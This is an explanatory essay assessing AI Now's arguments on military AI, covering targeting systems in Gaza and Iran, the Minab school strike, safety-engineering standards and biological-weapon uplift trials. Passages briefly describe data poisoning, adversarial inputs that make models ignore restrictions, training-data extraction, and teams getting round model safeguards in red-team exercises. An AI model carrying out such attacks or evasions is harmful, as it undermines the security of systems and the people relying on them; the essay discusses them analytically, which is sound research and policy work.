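# AI Now's argument that the focus on chemical, biological and nuclear misuse obscures the harms of military AI

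## What the authors argue

In October 2024 the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that studies the effects of AI on society, published *Mind the Gap*, a paper on AI and national security by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker. They argued that governments had focused on one danger, that an AI model might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and that this had drawn attention away from the AI that armed forces already used to watch people and pick targets. Khlaaf and West took the argument further in a second paper in April 2025, and Khlaaf was still making it in the press in late 2026.

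Khlaaf comes from safety engineering, the study of whether an aircraft or a power station will kill people when part of it fails. Her AI Now Institute profile lists safety audits of systems from drones to large nuclear power plants. She worked at OpenAI from late 2020 to mid-2021, while the company was developing risk assessments for its coding tool Codex, according to the introduction to an interview on AI Now's site, *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*. She is now AI Now's chief AI scientist. West, its co-executive director, has a doctorate in communication and studies the origins of commercial surveillance, according to her contributor page at Tech Policy Press. She and Whittaker were among three AI Now staff whom the US Federal Trade Commission appointed as advisers in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch. By 2024 Whittaker was president of the foundation behind Signal, the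 encrypted messaging app. The paper's engineering standards come from Khlaaf's field, and its focus on personal data comes from the study of surveillance and privacy.

### Terms and policy in 2024

A foundation model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is an AI model that developers can adapt to many tasks. CBRN weapons are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. ISTAR (intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance) is the military work of finding, watching and selecting targets, with or without AI. Khlaaf and colleagues give the MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted American aircraft, as an example of an ISTAR system.

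Much of the AI in this work consists of decision support systems, software that recommends or ranks options, such as targets, and leaves the formal decision to a person. In a television interview, Amanpour and Company's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), Khlaaf described systems that combine satellite images, social media feeds and intercepted communications to produce recommendations for an operator to approve. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks its targets without that approval. Khlaaf doubts that the difference always matters in practice, because people tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, which researchers call automation bias, and an operator with a few seconds to decide has little chance to check.

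Two executive orders by President Joe Biden set much of American AI policy when the paper came out. The order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. It also covered the security of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The order of February 2024 restricted the bulk transfer of Americans' sensitive personal data to "countries of concern". Export controls limited foreign access to some of the chips used in AI training. Meanwhile, AI companies were moving towards military customers, and in 2024 OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses.

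### Six claims

Khlaaf and colleagues do not number their claims, but the argument has six parts:

1. The danger that foundation models will help people make CBRN weapons is hypothetical.
2. ISTAR is where AI already endangers civilians.
3. Attention to CBRN has narrowed AI policy and hidden the risks of ISTAR.
4. Personal data inside commercial foundation models can help adversaries surveil and target people.
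5. Commercial foundation models give adversaries new ways to attack the military systems built on them.
6. Governments may therefore have to keep military AI and personal data apart from commercial foundation models.

Khlaaf and colleagues review published research, news reports and policy documents, and report no new experiments. They call this a "claim-oriented" analysis, a term from safety-critical industries, where assessors test a particular system against a claim narrow enough to be falsifiable. Khlaaf and colleagues do not test a particular system.

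The authors discuss only briefly the claim that CBRN misuse is hypothetical. They write that the policies of the time depended on an "unproven hypothesis" that more computation brings unforeseen abilities and so unforeseen risks, and they cite an article from the research organisation RAND on AI in biological attacks. They do not discuss uplift, which is how much better a person does at a dangerous task with an AI model than with other available resources. They therefore treat the claim more as a premise than as a finding. The summary on the institute's website, also titled *Mind the Gap*, instead describes CBRN concerns as "not most pressing", a comparison that could hold even if the CBRN danger were real.

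The authors illustrate the dangers of ISTAR with Gaza, where the Israeli military used three systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, that they say helped cause a heavy civilian death toll. They also give American examples involving foundation models or their makers. Microsoft pitched OpenAI's image generator DALL-E to the Pentagon to help computers "see" the battlefield. The contractor Primer advertised a platform that writes targeting reports from open-source intelligence, such as news and social media. Scale AI offered US Special Operations Command what it called an "AI ammo-factory".

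The third claim connects the first two: the authors argue that worry about CBRN led policymakers towards compute thresholds and limits on the release of model weights. Neither measure covers a modest model that a contractor has adapted for targeting, or restricts the use of personal data. Khlaaf and colleagues leave open whether policymakers omitted ISTAR deliberately or overlooked it, which matters because they claim that the focus on CBRN caused the omission. They show that the main measures of 2023 and 2024 left out ISTAR, but they offer no evidence that officials would have regulated it had they worried less about CBRN.

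### From personal data and security to separation

Khlaaf and colleagues also argue that controls should concentrate on data, because what sets an AI system apart is what it has learned. Researchers developed deep neural networks between the 1960s and the 1980s, and export controls already cover many of the chips and much of the software.

Commercial developers train their models on material scraped from the web or bought from data brokers, much of it personal data that can identify or trace a person. An adversary could recover pieces of this data from a model's outputs, a technique called training-data extraction that requires no access to the weights. An adversary could also use the model as it stands to draw conclusions about a person or a population. Khlaaf and colleagues see no reliable fix, and report that methods for making a model "unlearn" someone's data can expose that data to reconstruction.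 They also point to a gap in the February 2024 order, which restricted the sale of Americans' records to hostile countries but not the export of a model trained on the same records.

This last point is the most concrete part of the argument about personal data. The authors' surveillance example supports the argument less well. Someone had connected Meta's smart glasses to a facial recognition service, which returned web addresses, and a foundation model then inferred a stranger's name and job from those web pages. A model trained without any data about that person could presumably have done the same, so removing personal data from training sets would not have prevented it.

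The security argument concerns attacks on the military's own systems. An attacker can craft inputs that make a model err or ignore its restrictions. Attackers can also corrupt a model during training by planting material in its data that makes it misbehave, known as data poisoning, as can people who label data or rate the model's answers in bad faith. Militaries normally guard against such tampering through traceability, a documented record of everything that went into a system, including its data and labour. No such record exists for a commercial model trained on much of the web, and fine-tuning the model on military data does not create one. The authors hold that attackers could also get round any protections that fine-tuning added. They quote the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, who described commercial models as "not recommended for operational use cases".

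Each argument leads to a different form of separation. If nobody can reliably remove personal data from a finished model or stop it from leaking, the remaining option is to leave the data out from the start. A military that needs assurance also has to build on something other than commercial models if their contents can't be traced. Another reason for separation is that an adversary can study the commercial model that underlies a military system and use what it learns against the military version. The authors conclude cautiously that separation "may be necessary", but the institute's summary says that it "will be".

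The paper ends with five considerations for policymakers. The authors ask them to treat personal data in training sets as a national security risk, starting with existing data-protection law, and to require traceability for military AI. They propose assessing whether militaries can build models without commercial sources, and whether such models would be more accurate and protect intelligence better. They would also limit the flow of citizens' personal data and extend those limits to models trained on it. The fifth consideration is about human rights at home. Government agencies can buy data from brokers that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, and could use AI to automate coercive decisions with it, so the authors suggest restricting the purposes for which third parties may receive personal data for intelligence work. None of the five would forbid using AI to choose targets or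 set a minimum accuracy for targeting systems, which is surprising given how heavily the paper relies on deaths in Gaza.

### Precedent and the limits of separation

Khlaaf and colleagues say explicitly that Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy are not foundation models, but Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense*, which quotes all three authors, describes Lavender and Where's Daddy as foundation models. The paper uses these systems as a precedent to show that an army will act on error-prone predictions drawn from personal data. They cannot show that foundation models cause the same harm, and the American examples do not show it either, because they are mostly sales pitches.

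The precedent also fits the remedy poorly, because if Lavender is not a foundation model, separating military AI from commercial foundation models would not have affected it. Whittaker told Defense One that Ukraine could not build such a system because it lacks fine-grained surveillance data on the Russian population. This is good evidence that targeting of this kind depends on personal data. But the data she had in mind come from mass surveillance, and a state that conducts it has little need to extract anything from a chatbot.

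The later versions of the argument are stronger here. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, cite reporting that Israeli forces used foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, and they warn that errors could feed into systems such as Lavender. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which the conflict monitor Airwars made with AI Now in July 2026, works through a fictional strike. A language model translates a text message as "launching soon", which sets off an emergency protocol. An older kind of risk-scoring system, built on decision trees, rates the phone's owner seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy force. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence. The fictional case can't show how often such things happen, but it describes a mechanism that the 2024 paper lacked, in which a foundation model feeds one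 faulty input into a chain of older tools and a rushed review fails to catch it.

The authors also concede that military-only models would still be inaccurate and would still leak data through their outputs. Separation would therefore help with tampering and the origin of the data, but do much less about the errors that kill civilians. Khlaaf has since told Amanpour and Company that general commercial models are much less accurate at military tasks than purpose-built ones, so separation would have some value for accuracy too. She added that the purpose-built models also had accuracy problems. The case for separation is strongest as advice to a military about its own security, and weak as a way to protect the people that military is targeting.

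Khlaaf and colleagues discount CBRN misuse as hypothetical, but they cite no case of a hostile state extracting personal data from a commercial model and using it to target anyone. By their own test, much of their fourth claim is hypothetical too. They also describe foundation models as both too unreliable for the battlefield and useful to adversaries. Both can be true, because a government that wants to round up a minority may tolerate errors that a military bound by the laws of war may not.

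### The quarrel over the word "safety"

*Mind the Gap* was about which risks policymakers discuss. In April 2025, Khlaaf and West turned to who decides how much risk is acceptable. They argue that AI companies and organisations devoted to "AI safety" have engaged in "safety revisionism" by keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering but changing what it means.

A safety engineer asks whether a given system, in a given use and setting, will harm people, and how often. Khlaaf and West quote an international standard that defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". They argue that AI safety has replaced the engineer's question with questions about whether a model pursues the goals people intend (alignment) and what it could do or help someone do (general capabilities). Neither answer gives the failure rate of a particular system in a particular war. Khlaaf and West point out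 that aviation authorities certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, and that no test exists for vehicles in general.

Their best example is the safety case, which traditionally means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one application in one defined environment. The safety target is set first, and the safety case shows that the system meets it. Khlaaf and West contrast this with the frontier safety framework, a company's own policy stating which dangerous model capabilities trigger which safeguards. They object that Google DeepMind's framework uses a safety case to set the target. They also quote a claim from the companies' frameworks that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", and note that nobody has defined or quantified catastrophe. The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed too. In cybersecurity it means a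 staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to intruders, while in AI it usually means probing a model for harmful outputs. A military official who sees these terms could wrongly assume that the work they traditionally describe has been done.

This complaint is fair when a company sells a model for a defined military job. It is weaker as a criticism of capability tests, because a company worried that an unknown customer might misuse a general product has no single operating environment to analyse and has to ask what the product can do. Khlaaf and West accept that applying safety engineering to capability tests can be constructive, but they object to treating the result as evidence of safety.

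Khlaaf and West rely on Chauncey Starr for the question of who should set the limits on risk. Starr was an American nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project, thought President Truman was right to bomb Hiroshima, and later pioneered the mathematical analysis of risk. They say his work distinguishes risk tolerance, the amount of risk that a society or a person will bear, from a risk threshold, the level above which someone must act and below which people may accept the risk. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, which is close to the risks of ordinary life. Engineers can check a design against such a figure, for instance by using safety integrity levels, which grade how rarely a protective system may fail.

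Starr also distinguished two ways of valuing harm. The societal scale considers the chance of an event that kills many people. The individual scale gives harm more weight when it is concentrated on one person, so one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. He held that democracies mix the two, while autocracies and military organisations lean towards the societal scale. He also held that technical experts in a democracy have done their job once they have quantified the risk, and he saw experts who also make the decision as a sign of autocracy. Khlaaf and West apply this to AI, arguing that companies and safety organisations decide for everyone else how many deaths are tolerable when they invoke a race with China to justify rapid military adoption.

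Starr's division of labour between expert and public applies directly to companies that write their own thresholds. His remark about the societal scale is less useful to the argument, because he associated that scale with military organisations in general, and finding it in military AI is weak evidence of a slide towards autocracy. Starr also did not always leave it to the public to say what risk it would accept. Otway and Cohen, in *Revealed Preferences*, describe him as the most notable user of a method that infers society's tolerance for risk from recorded statistics rather than surveys. Having an expert infer the public's wishes from historical data is quite different from the deliberation among citizens, legislatures and courts that Khlaaf and West want. In war, the civilians most at risk from a targeting system usually live in another country and have no vote on the threshold, a problem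 that nuclear power mostly did not have. Khlaaf and West touch on this when they say that governments must settle "to whom safety is afforded".

Khlaaf and West also describe a whole field from a small sample. To support the claim that AI safety advocates want faster military adoption, they repeatedly cite the same few newspaper and magazine articles, including one co-written by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety with Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google. The target has also shifted over time. In September 2026, according to AI Now Institute's *Related Press*, Khlaaf told *Nature* that AI's unreliability in life-or-death settings worried her far more than the threat of human extinction, which she called "fear-mongering". A person using a model to make a pathogen and an AI system escaping human control are different hypotheses with different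 evidence, so an objection to one does not carry over to the other.

Khlaaf combined the two papers' arguments in her Amanpour interview of March 2026, when the US military was reportedly using AI in its war with Iran. She said Anthropic had built its safety framework around CBRN, when a company whose models inform military decisions should worry much more about the accuracy of targeting. Anthropic had objected to the use of its models in autonomous weapons, saying they were not reliable enough. Khlaaf replied that in that case they were not reliable enough for decision support either. Her inference holds to the extent that the operators who approve targets defer to the machine, a tendency known as automation bias.

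## What reports from the battlefield show

The claim that AI used in ISTAR already endangers civilians depends mostly on journalism, because armed forces publish little about their targeting software. The reports leave little doubt that armies use AI to find and rank targets, but they seldom establish that the AI, rather than the data it received or the rules its users followed, caused a particular death.

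### Gaza

The best-known account of Lavender, a machine-learning system that scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, appeared in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 in April 2024. Yuval Abraham wrote it after interviewing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army came to rely on it after checking several hundred names and finding about 90% of them correct. Some officers spent around 20 seconds on a name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Another system, Where's Daddy, then alerted them when a marked person came home. Gospel, a related system, recommended buildings as targets rather than people.

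If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though nobody outside the army knows how many of those people the army attacked. The officers also said that early in the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and that it often bombed such men at home. People made those decisions, and the bombing would have killed many families even if every name on the list had been correct.

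The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two sides disagree about how much the score influenced targeting, and outsiders can't settle this without the army's records. Abraham's sources are good evidence that officers used Lavender's output to choose people to kill, but not of how many people died because Lavender was wrong.

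Khlaaf and West point to another weak step, which the *Washington Post* reported in December 2024. An Israeli algorithm estimated how many civilians a strike would affect by counting phones connected to nearby cell towers. It left out people whose phones were switched off or out of power, and children without phones. These omissions lower the estimate, so an officer weighing civilian deaths against military gain would underestimate the deaths.

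The main evidence that foundation models translated intercepted messages in Gaza is a February 2025 Associated Press investigation by Michael Biesecker, Sam Mednick and Garance Burke, who reported that the models were American commercial ones. In an August 2026 interview with the news programme Democracy Now! about the Airwars project, Khlaaf described one mistake from that investigation, in which the software mistook an Arabic reference to a payment for a reference to a weapon. The mistake could have put people who were discussing money on a target list. According to the Associated Press, the person checking the translation missed it at first, and another officer caught it by chance. The military said that its analysts used AI to help identify targets but examined them independently with senior officers. A foundation model clearly made an error inside a targeting process, but nobody has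 shown that the error led to a strike.

### Maven and Claude in Iran

The main American targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) traces it to a 2017 Pentagon project that used computer vision to sort through drone footage. The system now combines radar signals, satellite images and intercepted communications in one display, identifies targets, and proposes which unit should strike them and with which weapons.

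Anthropic's language model Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. Klare writes that commanders could use the combination to list targets by type, rank them by importance, and produce new lists from damage reports after a strike. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Albergotti (2026) describes a smaller role for Claude in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, relying mostly on unnamed former officials and people familiar with the bombing. In this account, Claude scans and summarises documents, and language models are still far from being able to make targeting decisions. If Albergotti is right, Claude's errors would mainly reach a target list through an analyst who trusted a bad summary.

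The speed of the campaign is easier to document. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to a White House count that Klare cites. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports that 20 soldiers using Maven in exercises handled a targeting workload that had needed 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that the army set a new goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. Split among 20 soldiers, that would leave each a little over a minute per decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

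That assurance is hard to test for any single strike. Newswav's *We want to use it for everything* raises the possibility that the US does not record its use of AI in individual airstrikes. When Airwars asked about a strike on 2 February 2024 that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, US Central Command replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication" of AI in the targeting. If the US keeps no such records, an investigation could find no indication of AI even if it had been used.

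One older case does connect an AI output to civilian deaths. In 2019, American special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. According to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), published with Airwars, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The vehicle was carrying farm labourers home from an olive press. Two died and a third lost an arm. The military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review.

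The software correctly detected a vehicle. The fatal mistake was treating the people inside as a threat, which a more accurate detector would not have prevented. Shabibi also writes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair answer to Maven's advocates, but heavier bombing or looser rules could also explain a rise in deaths after the military adopted AI.

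### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attack killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children; other reports give somewhat higher totals. Critics blamed AI within days. By 13 March, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), attributed the strike partly to Maven's recommendations. An AI system wrote the entry, and the OECD does not present such entries as its official view.

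The early leaks pointed to old data. The *New York Times* reported on 11 March that officials thought new technology an unlikely cause and blamed human error. Albergotti's sources agreed, saying that the compound was probably on a list that Central Command had built up over decades and that analysts had missed public information about the school. According to The Decoder's summary of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no connection to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the record.

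In Klare's account, AI may have played a larger role. He writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school was on an AI-generated target list that lacked adequate human supervision. That would be compatible with the old-data explanation, since software that builds a list from a wrong record would repeat the mistake. But it conflicts with Albergotti's suggestion that the target came from a list people made long before the war.

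Khlaaf said in the August interview that it was still unclear to her what had caused the strike and whether AI had played any part. Later reports have not settled the question. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime in Minab. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission thought the US had aimed at the school building itself, rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the military site next door. This finding is consistent with the old-data explanation, because planners who mistook the building for a naval facility would also have aimed at it, but it doesn't explain how the building got on the target list. By late November, O'Connor was citing media reports that attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and an over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had still not released its own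 findings.

Present evidence doesn't show whether an AI error caused the deaths in the Minab school strike. That will remain unclear at least until investigators establish how AI may have been used at each step, as Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* asks.

### The Chinese ship

The clearest reported failure of a language model in the Iran war caused no deaths. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that an intelligence report in the spring of 2026 had wrongly described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises how the mistake spread. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence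 on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which looked like any other as it circulated through the military.

Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Central Command did not immediately respond to AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

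This is close to what Khlaaf and her colleagues had warned of. A general-purpose model made a factual error, a second use of AI hid its source, and reviewers caught the error late. CNN also found that the military had no single standard for checking information produced by AI. It is still unknown how often analysts use chatbots this way and how many false reports their colleagues catch early.

The account rests on four anonymous sources. The versions in Schuler and The Straits Times come from the same CNN article, so they don't independently confirm it. Anonymous insiders can establish that a system exists, how their unit used it, and that a particular mistake happened, especially when several agree and documents support them. But they can't establish an error rate, because nobody knows which cases they left out, and they are poorly placed to say what would have happened without the AI. Some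 also have reasons to favor one explanation, since an official may want to protect a software program and a supplier may want to blame the analysts. The same limits apply to Albergotti's sources, who said AI was not to blame for Minab, and to Abraham's, who implicated Lavender.

### Where "30 to 60%" comes from

In the Democracy Now! interview, Khlaaf said that the baseline accuracy and reliability of these systems was 30 to 60%, and that this was not really different from indiscriminate targeting. She gave no source, but the range closely matches figures from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps that Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in February 2024. Maven correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in snow, while soldiers were correct 84% of the time.

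If the range comes from those figures, it measures image recognition and predates the addition of Claude to Maven. The figures do not measure how well a language model translates Arabic or summarises an intelligence file. They are also old for such a fast-moving field. Klare and Albergotti report a good deal about what Maven did in Iran but give no newer accuracy rate. A June 2025 report on The Republic of Agora (2025) urged the Pentagon to develop tools to measure and predict the accuracy of its algorithms, which suggests that the military lacked good numbers.

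Even if the 60% figure were correct, it would not mean that 40% of strikes hit the wrong thing. A single accuracy figure combines errors that might kill civilians, such as mistaking a bus for a tank, with errors that do not, such as overlooking a tank.

### How errors add up along a kill chain

"Kill chain" is the military term for the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional strike in which one tool's error becomes the next tool's input. Errors add up quickly over several stages. If three stages are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in 72.9% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and at least one is wrong in the other 27.1%.

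Independence is a strong assumption, because stages that draw on the same outdated database will tend to fail together. If each stage is right 90% of the time, the chance that all three are right can range from 70%, if no two stages fail on the same case, to 90%, if they always fail together.

A reviewer may also catch an error in the chain before it leads to a wrongful strike. In the independent example, about 2.7% of all cases go forward with an error if the reviewer catches nine in ten faulty recommendations, and about 24.4% do if the reviewer catches only one in ten. The strength of the kill-chain argument therefore depends heavily on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. Because of this bias, Khlaaf considers the line between decision support and autonomous weapons superficial in practice. Klare quotes a similar warning from Nilza Amaral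 of the research institute Chatham House that human approval could become a formality.

The reported cases are consistent with that warning, but they don't measure the bias. Twenty seconds per name in Gaza left little time for checking, and someone noticed the mistranslation only by luck. In the Chinese ship case, however, officials did check and stopped the operation. The Minab case shows that people also repeat errors from ordinary databases.

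### Safety integrity levels

Khlaaf and West offer safety integrity levels (SILs) as an example for military AI. SILs apply to protective functions, such as the automatic shutdown of a chemical plant when pressure rises too high. Engineers call each occasion when the shutdown has to act a demand, and the probability of failure on demand is the share of demands on which it fails.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces risk |
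|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The last column is one divided by the probability of failure. A shutdown that fails once in 100 demands makes the accident it guards against 100 times rarer.

Khlaaf and West say that deployed systems perform far below the thresholds of other fields. However, Khlaaf's 30 to 60% can't be compared directly with this table to show that military AI falls below even the lowest level. Classification accuracy counts correct labels among everything a system looks at, while a failure rate on demand counts only the moments when protection was needed. If 990 of 1,000 buildings are military and 10 are schools, software that labels every building military is 99% accurate, but as a protection for schools it fails on 100% of demands.

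The example also shows how a targeting system could have a proper safety target. The demand would be a civilian site appearing among the proposed targets, and the protective function would be every safeguard meant to remove it, including database checks and human review. In exercises, a military could plant known schools and hospitals among the proposed targets and measure how often the safeguards fail to remove them. That failure rate would be more informative than an accuracy score, and it would cover failures like the one at Minab whether or not AI caused them.

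### Compared with whom?

Defenders of military AI reply that people make terrible mistakes too. O'Connor recalls that in 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and that investigators blamed an overwhelmed crew. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the mistake at Minab, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. He compares the debate to the one over self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers but attract more outrage when they crash. On this view, an army should ask whether fewer civilians die when AI assists or replaces human analysts, and refusing an imperfect system could lead to more deaths.

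Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as the standard. The classic studies of risk did not use it, they write, because no human worker could stand in for a nuclear reactor. Safety engineers care about the harm a system does when it fails, whether or not a person used to do the job. They add that AI fails differently from people and in ways that are hard to predict, and they cite research on how misleading comparisons with human drivers excused unreliable self-driving software.

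AI Now makes a good point about unfamiliar failures, since a reviewer trained to spot human mistakes may not recognise a machine's. But the comparison with human analysts still matters. A commander who turns off the software still has to choose targets somehow, and if AI exceeds an absolute limit on risk, human analysts may exceed it by more. The sensible course is to set a limit that no method may exceed, then compare the methods that meet it.

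The comparison has to include the number of strikes. If AI halved the rate of wrongful strikes but let an army carry out ten times as many strikes overall, there would be five times as many wrongful ones. Albergotti concedes that automation could make deadly errors at scale. His Minab example also shows only what AI might have done, and it involves software that searches for schools near proposed targets, which is a different product from software that proposes more targets. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, and so don't get them. He thought the larger risk was that nobody checks the results afterwards, so an army can't tell whether its tools have made things better or worse.

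## What experiments show about weapons misuse and model security

Researchers can test whether AI would help someone make a weapon, which is more direct than reconstructing an air strike. They give some people a language model, leave others with only the internet, and measure the uplift, which is the difference in how well the two groups do on a dangerous task or a harmless stand-in for one. Most public trials concern biology, so there is much less evidence on chemical and nuclear weapons.

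### The evidence in 2024

When Khlaaf and colleagues called the CBRN danger hypothetical, they cited a RAND article about a red-team exercise. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the exercise in full. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers planning a biological attack in one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. Eight experts in biology or security then scored the plans from 1 to 9. A plan's final score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores, which is lower than the ordinary average when the two scores differ. For example, scores of 9 and 1 give 3 instead of 5.

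Plans made with a model averaged 3.30, and plans made without one averaged 3.52. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). The experts rated none of the plans satisfactory.

That was fair support for the word "hypothetical" at the time, but the study was small, with only four teams working without a model. The models were from the summer of 2023, and one refused many detailed questions, so the result partly measures how well its safeguards worked. An extra team, skilled at getting round such safeguards, had the highest score, 5.24. However, it skipped the formal review that lowered everyone else's scores, and its members succeeded mainly by reading published papers. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model, but they did not measure how far the models were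 from being useful.

OpenAI ran a larger trial with 50 experts and 50 students, comparing the use of GPT-4 and the web with the web alone. A table of the main uplift studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the result as mild uplift at most and not statistically significant. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the OpenAI and RAND studies both had too many limitations to settle the matter.

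### Novices at the computer and in the laboratory

Later trials gave very different results depending on whether people worked at a computer or a laboratory bench. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology problems to solve on a computer, some with a time limit of 13 hours. Novices who could use several models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken without AI. The study came largely from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the contractor Scale AI.

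The effect is too large to attribute to chance, but the ratio doesn't show how many answers were right. If the internet group got 5% right, a 4.16-fold improvement would still leave about 79% wrong. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tests, so those comparisons depend on very few participants. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

Models also do well by themselves. Zhang and colleagues cite a result in which the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory troubleshooting. In their own study, models working alone often beat the novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not know how to use the models effectively.

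The laboratory results are much less dramatic. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so refusals were less of a problem than in the RAND exercise.

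Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

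Using a statistical model chosen after the trial, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures. Of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, they reached 21 more often than the other group did. Both groups still named YouTube as their most useful resource.

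One explanation for the gap between the two trials is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by doing laboratory work. A model can explain a technique but can't do it for them. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another explanation in the laboratory trial's chat logs and notebooks. One task began with a planning step on the computer, where a model should have been most helpful. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right. The notebooks showed that only 29 of them went on to use a plan that could have worked. The others often didn't because the model had given them bad advice. Twelve of the 29 succeeded, so the success rate at the bench was about 41% rather than 21% (12 out of 56).

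The 41% may be somewhat too high, because people who spot a bad plan may also be better at practical work. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. If they are right, a repeat of the trial today could find more uplift, though nobody can estimate how much from the old data. Three of the people behind the reanalysis work in a field that has long warned about this danger. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing from their own laboratory experience that inexperience is a weak defence. The trial supports them on one task, growing cells, which 55% of the novices managed with the internet alone, but not on the whole sequence, which about 94% of participants failed to complete.

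### The trials that companies cite

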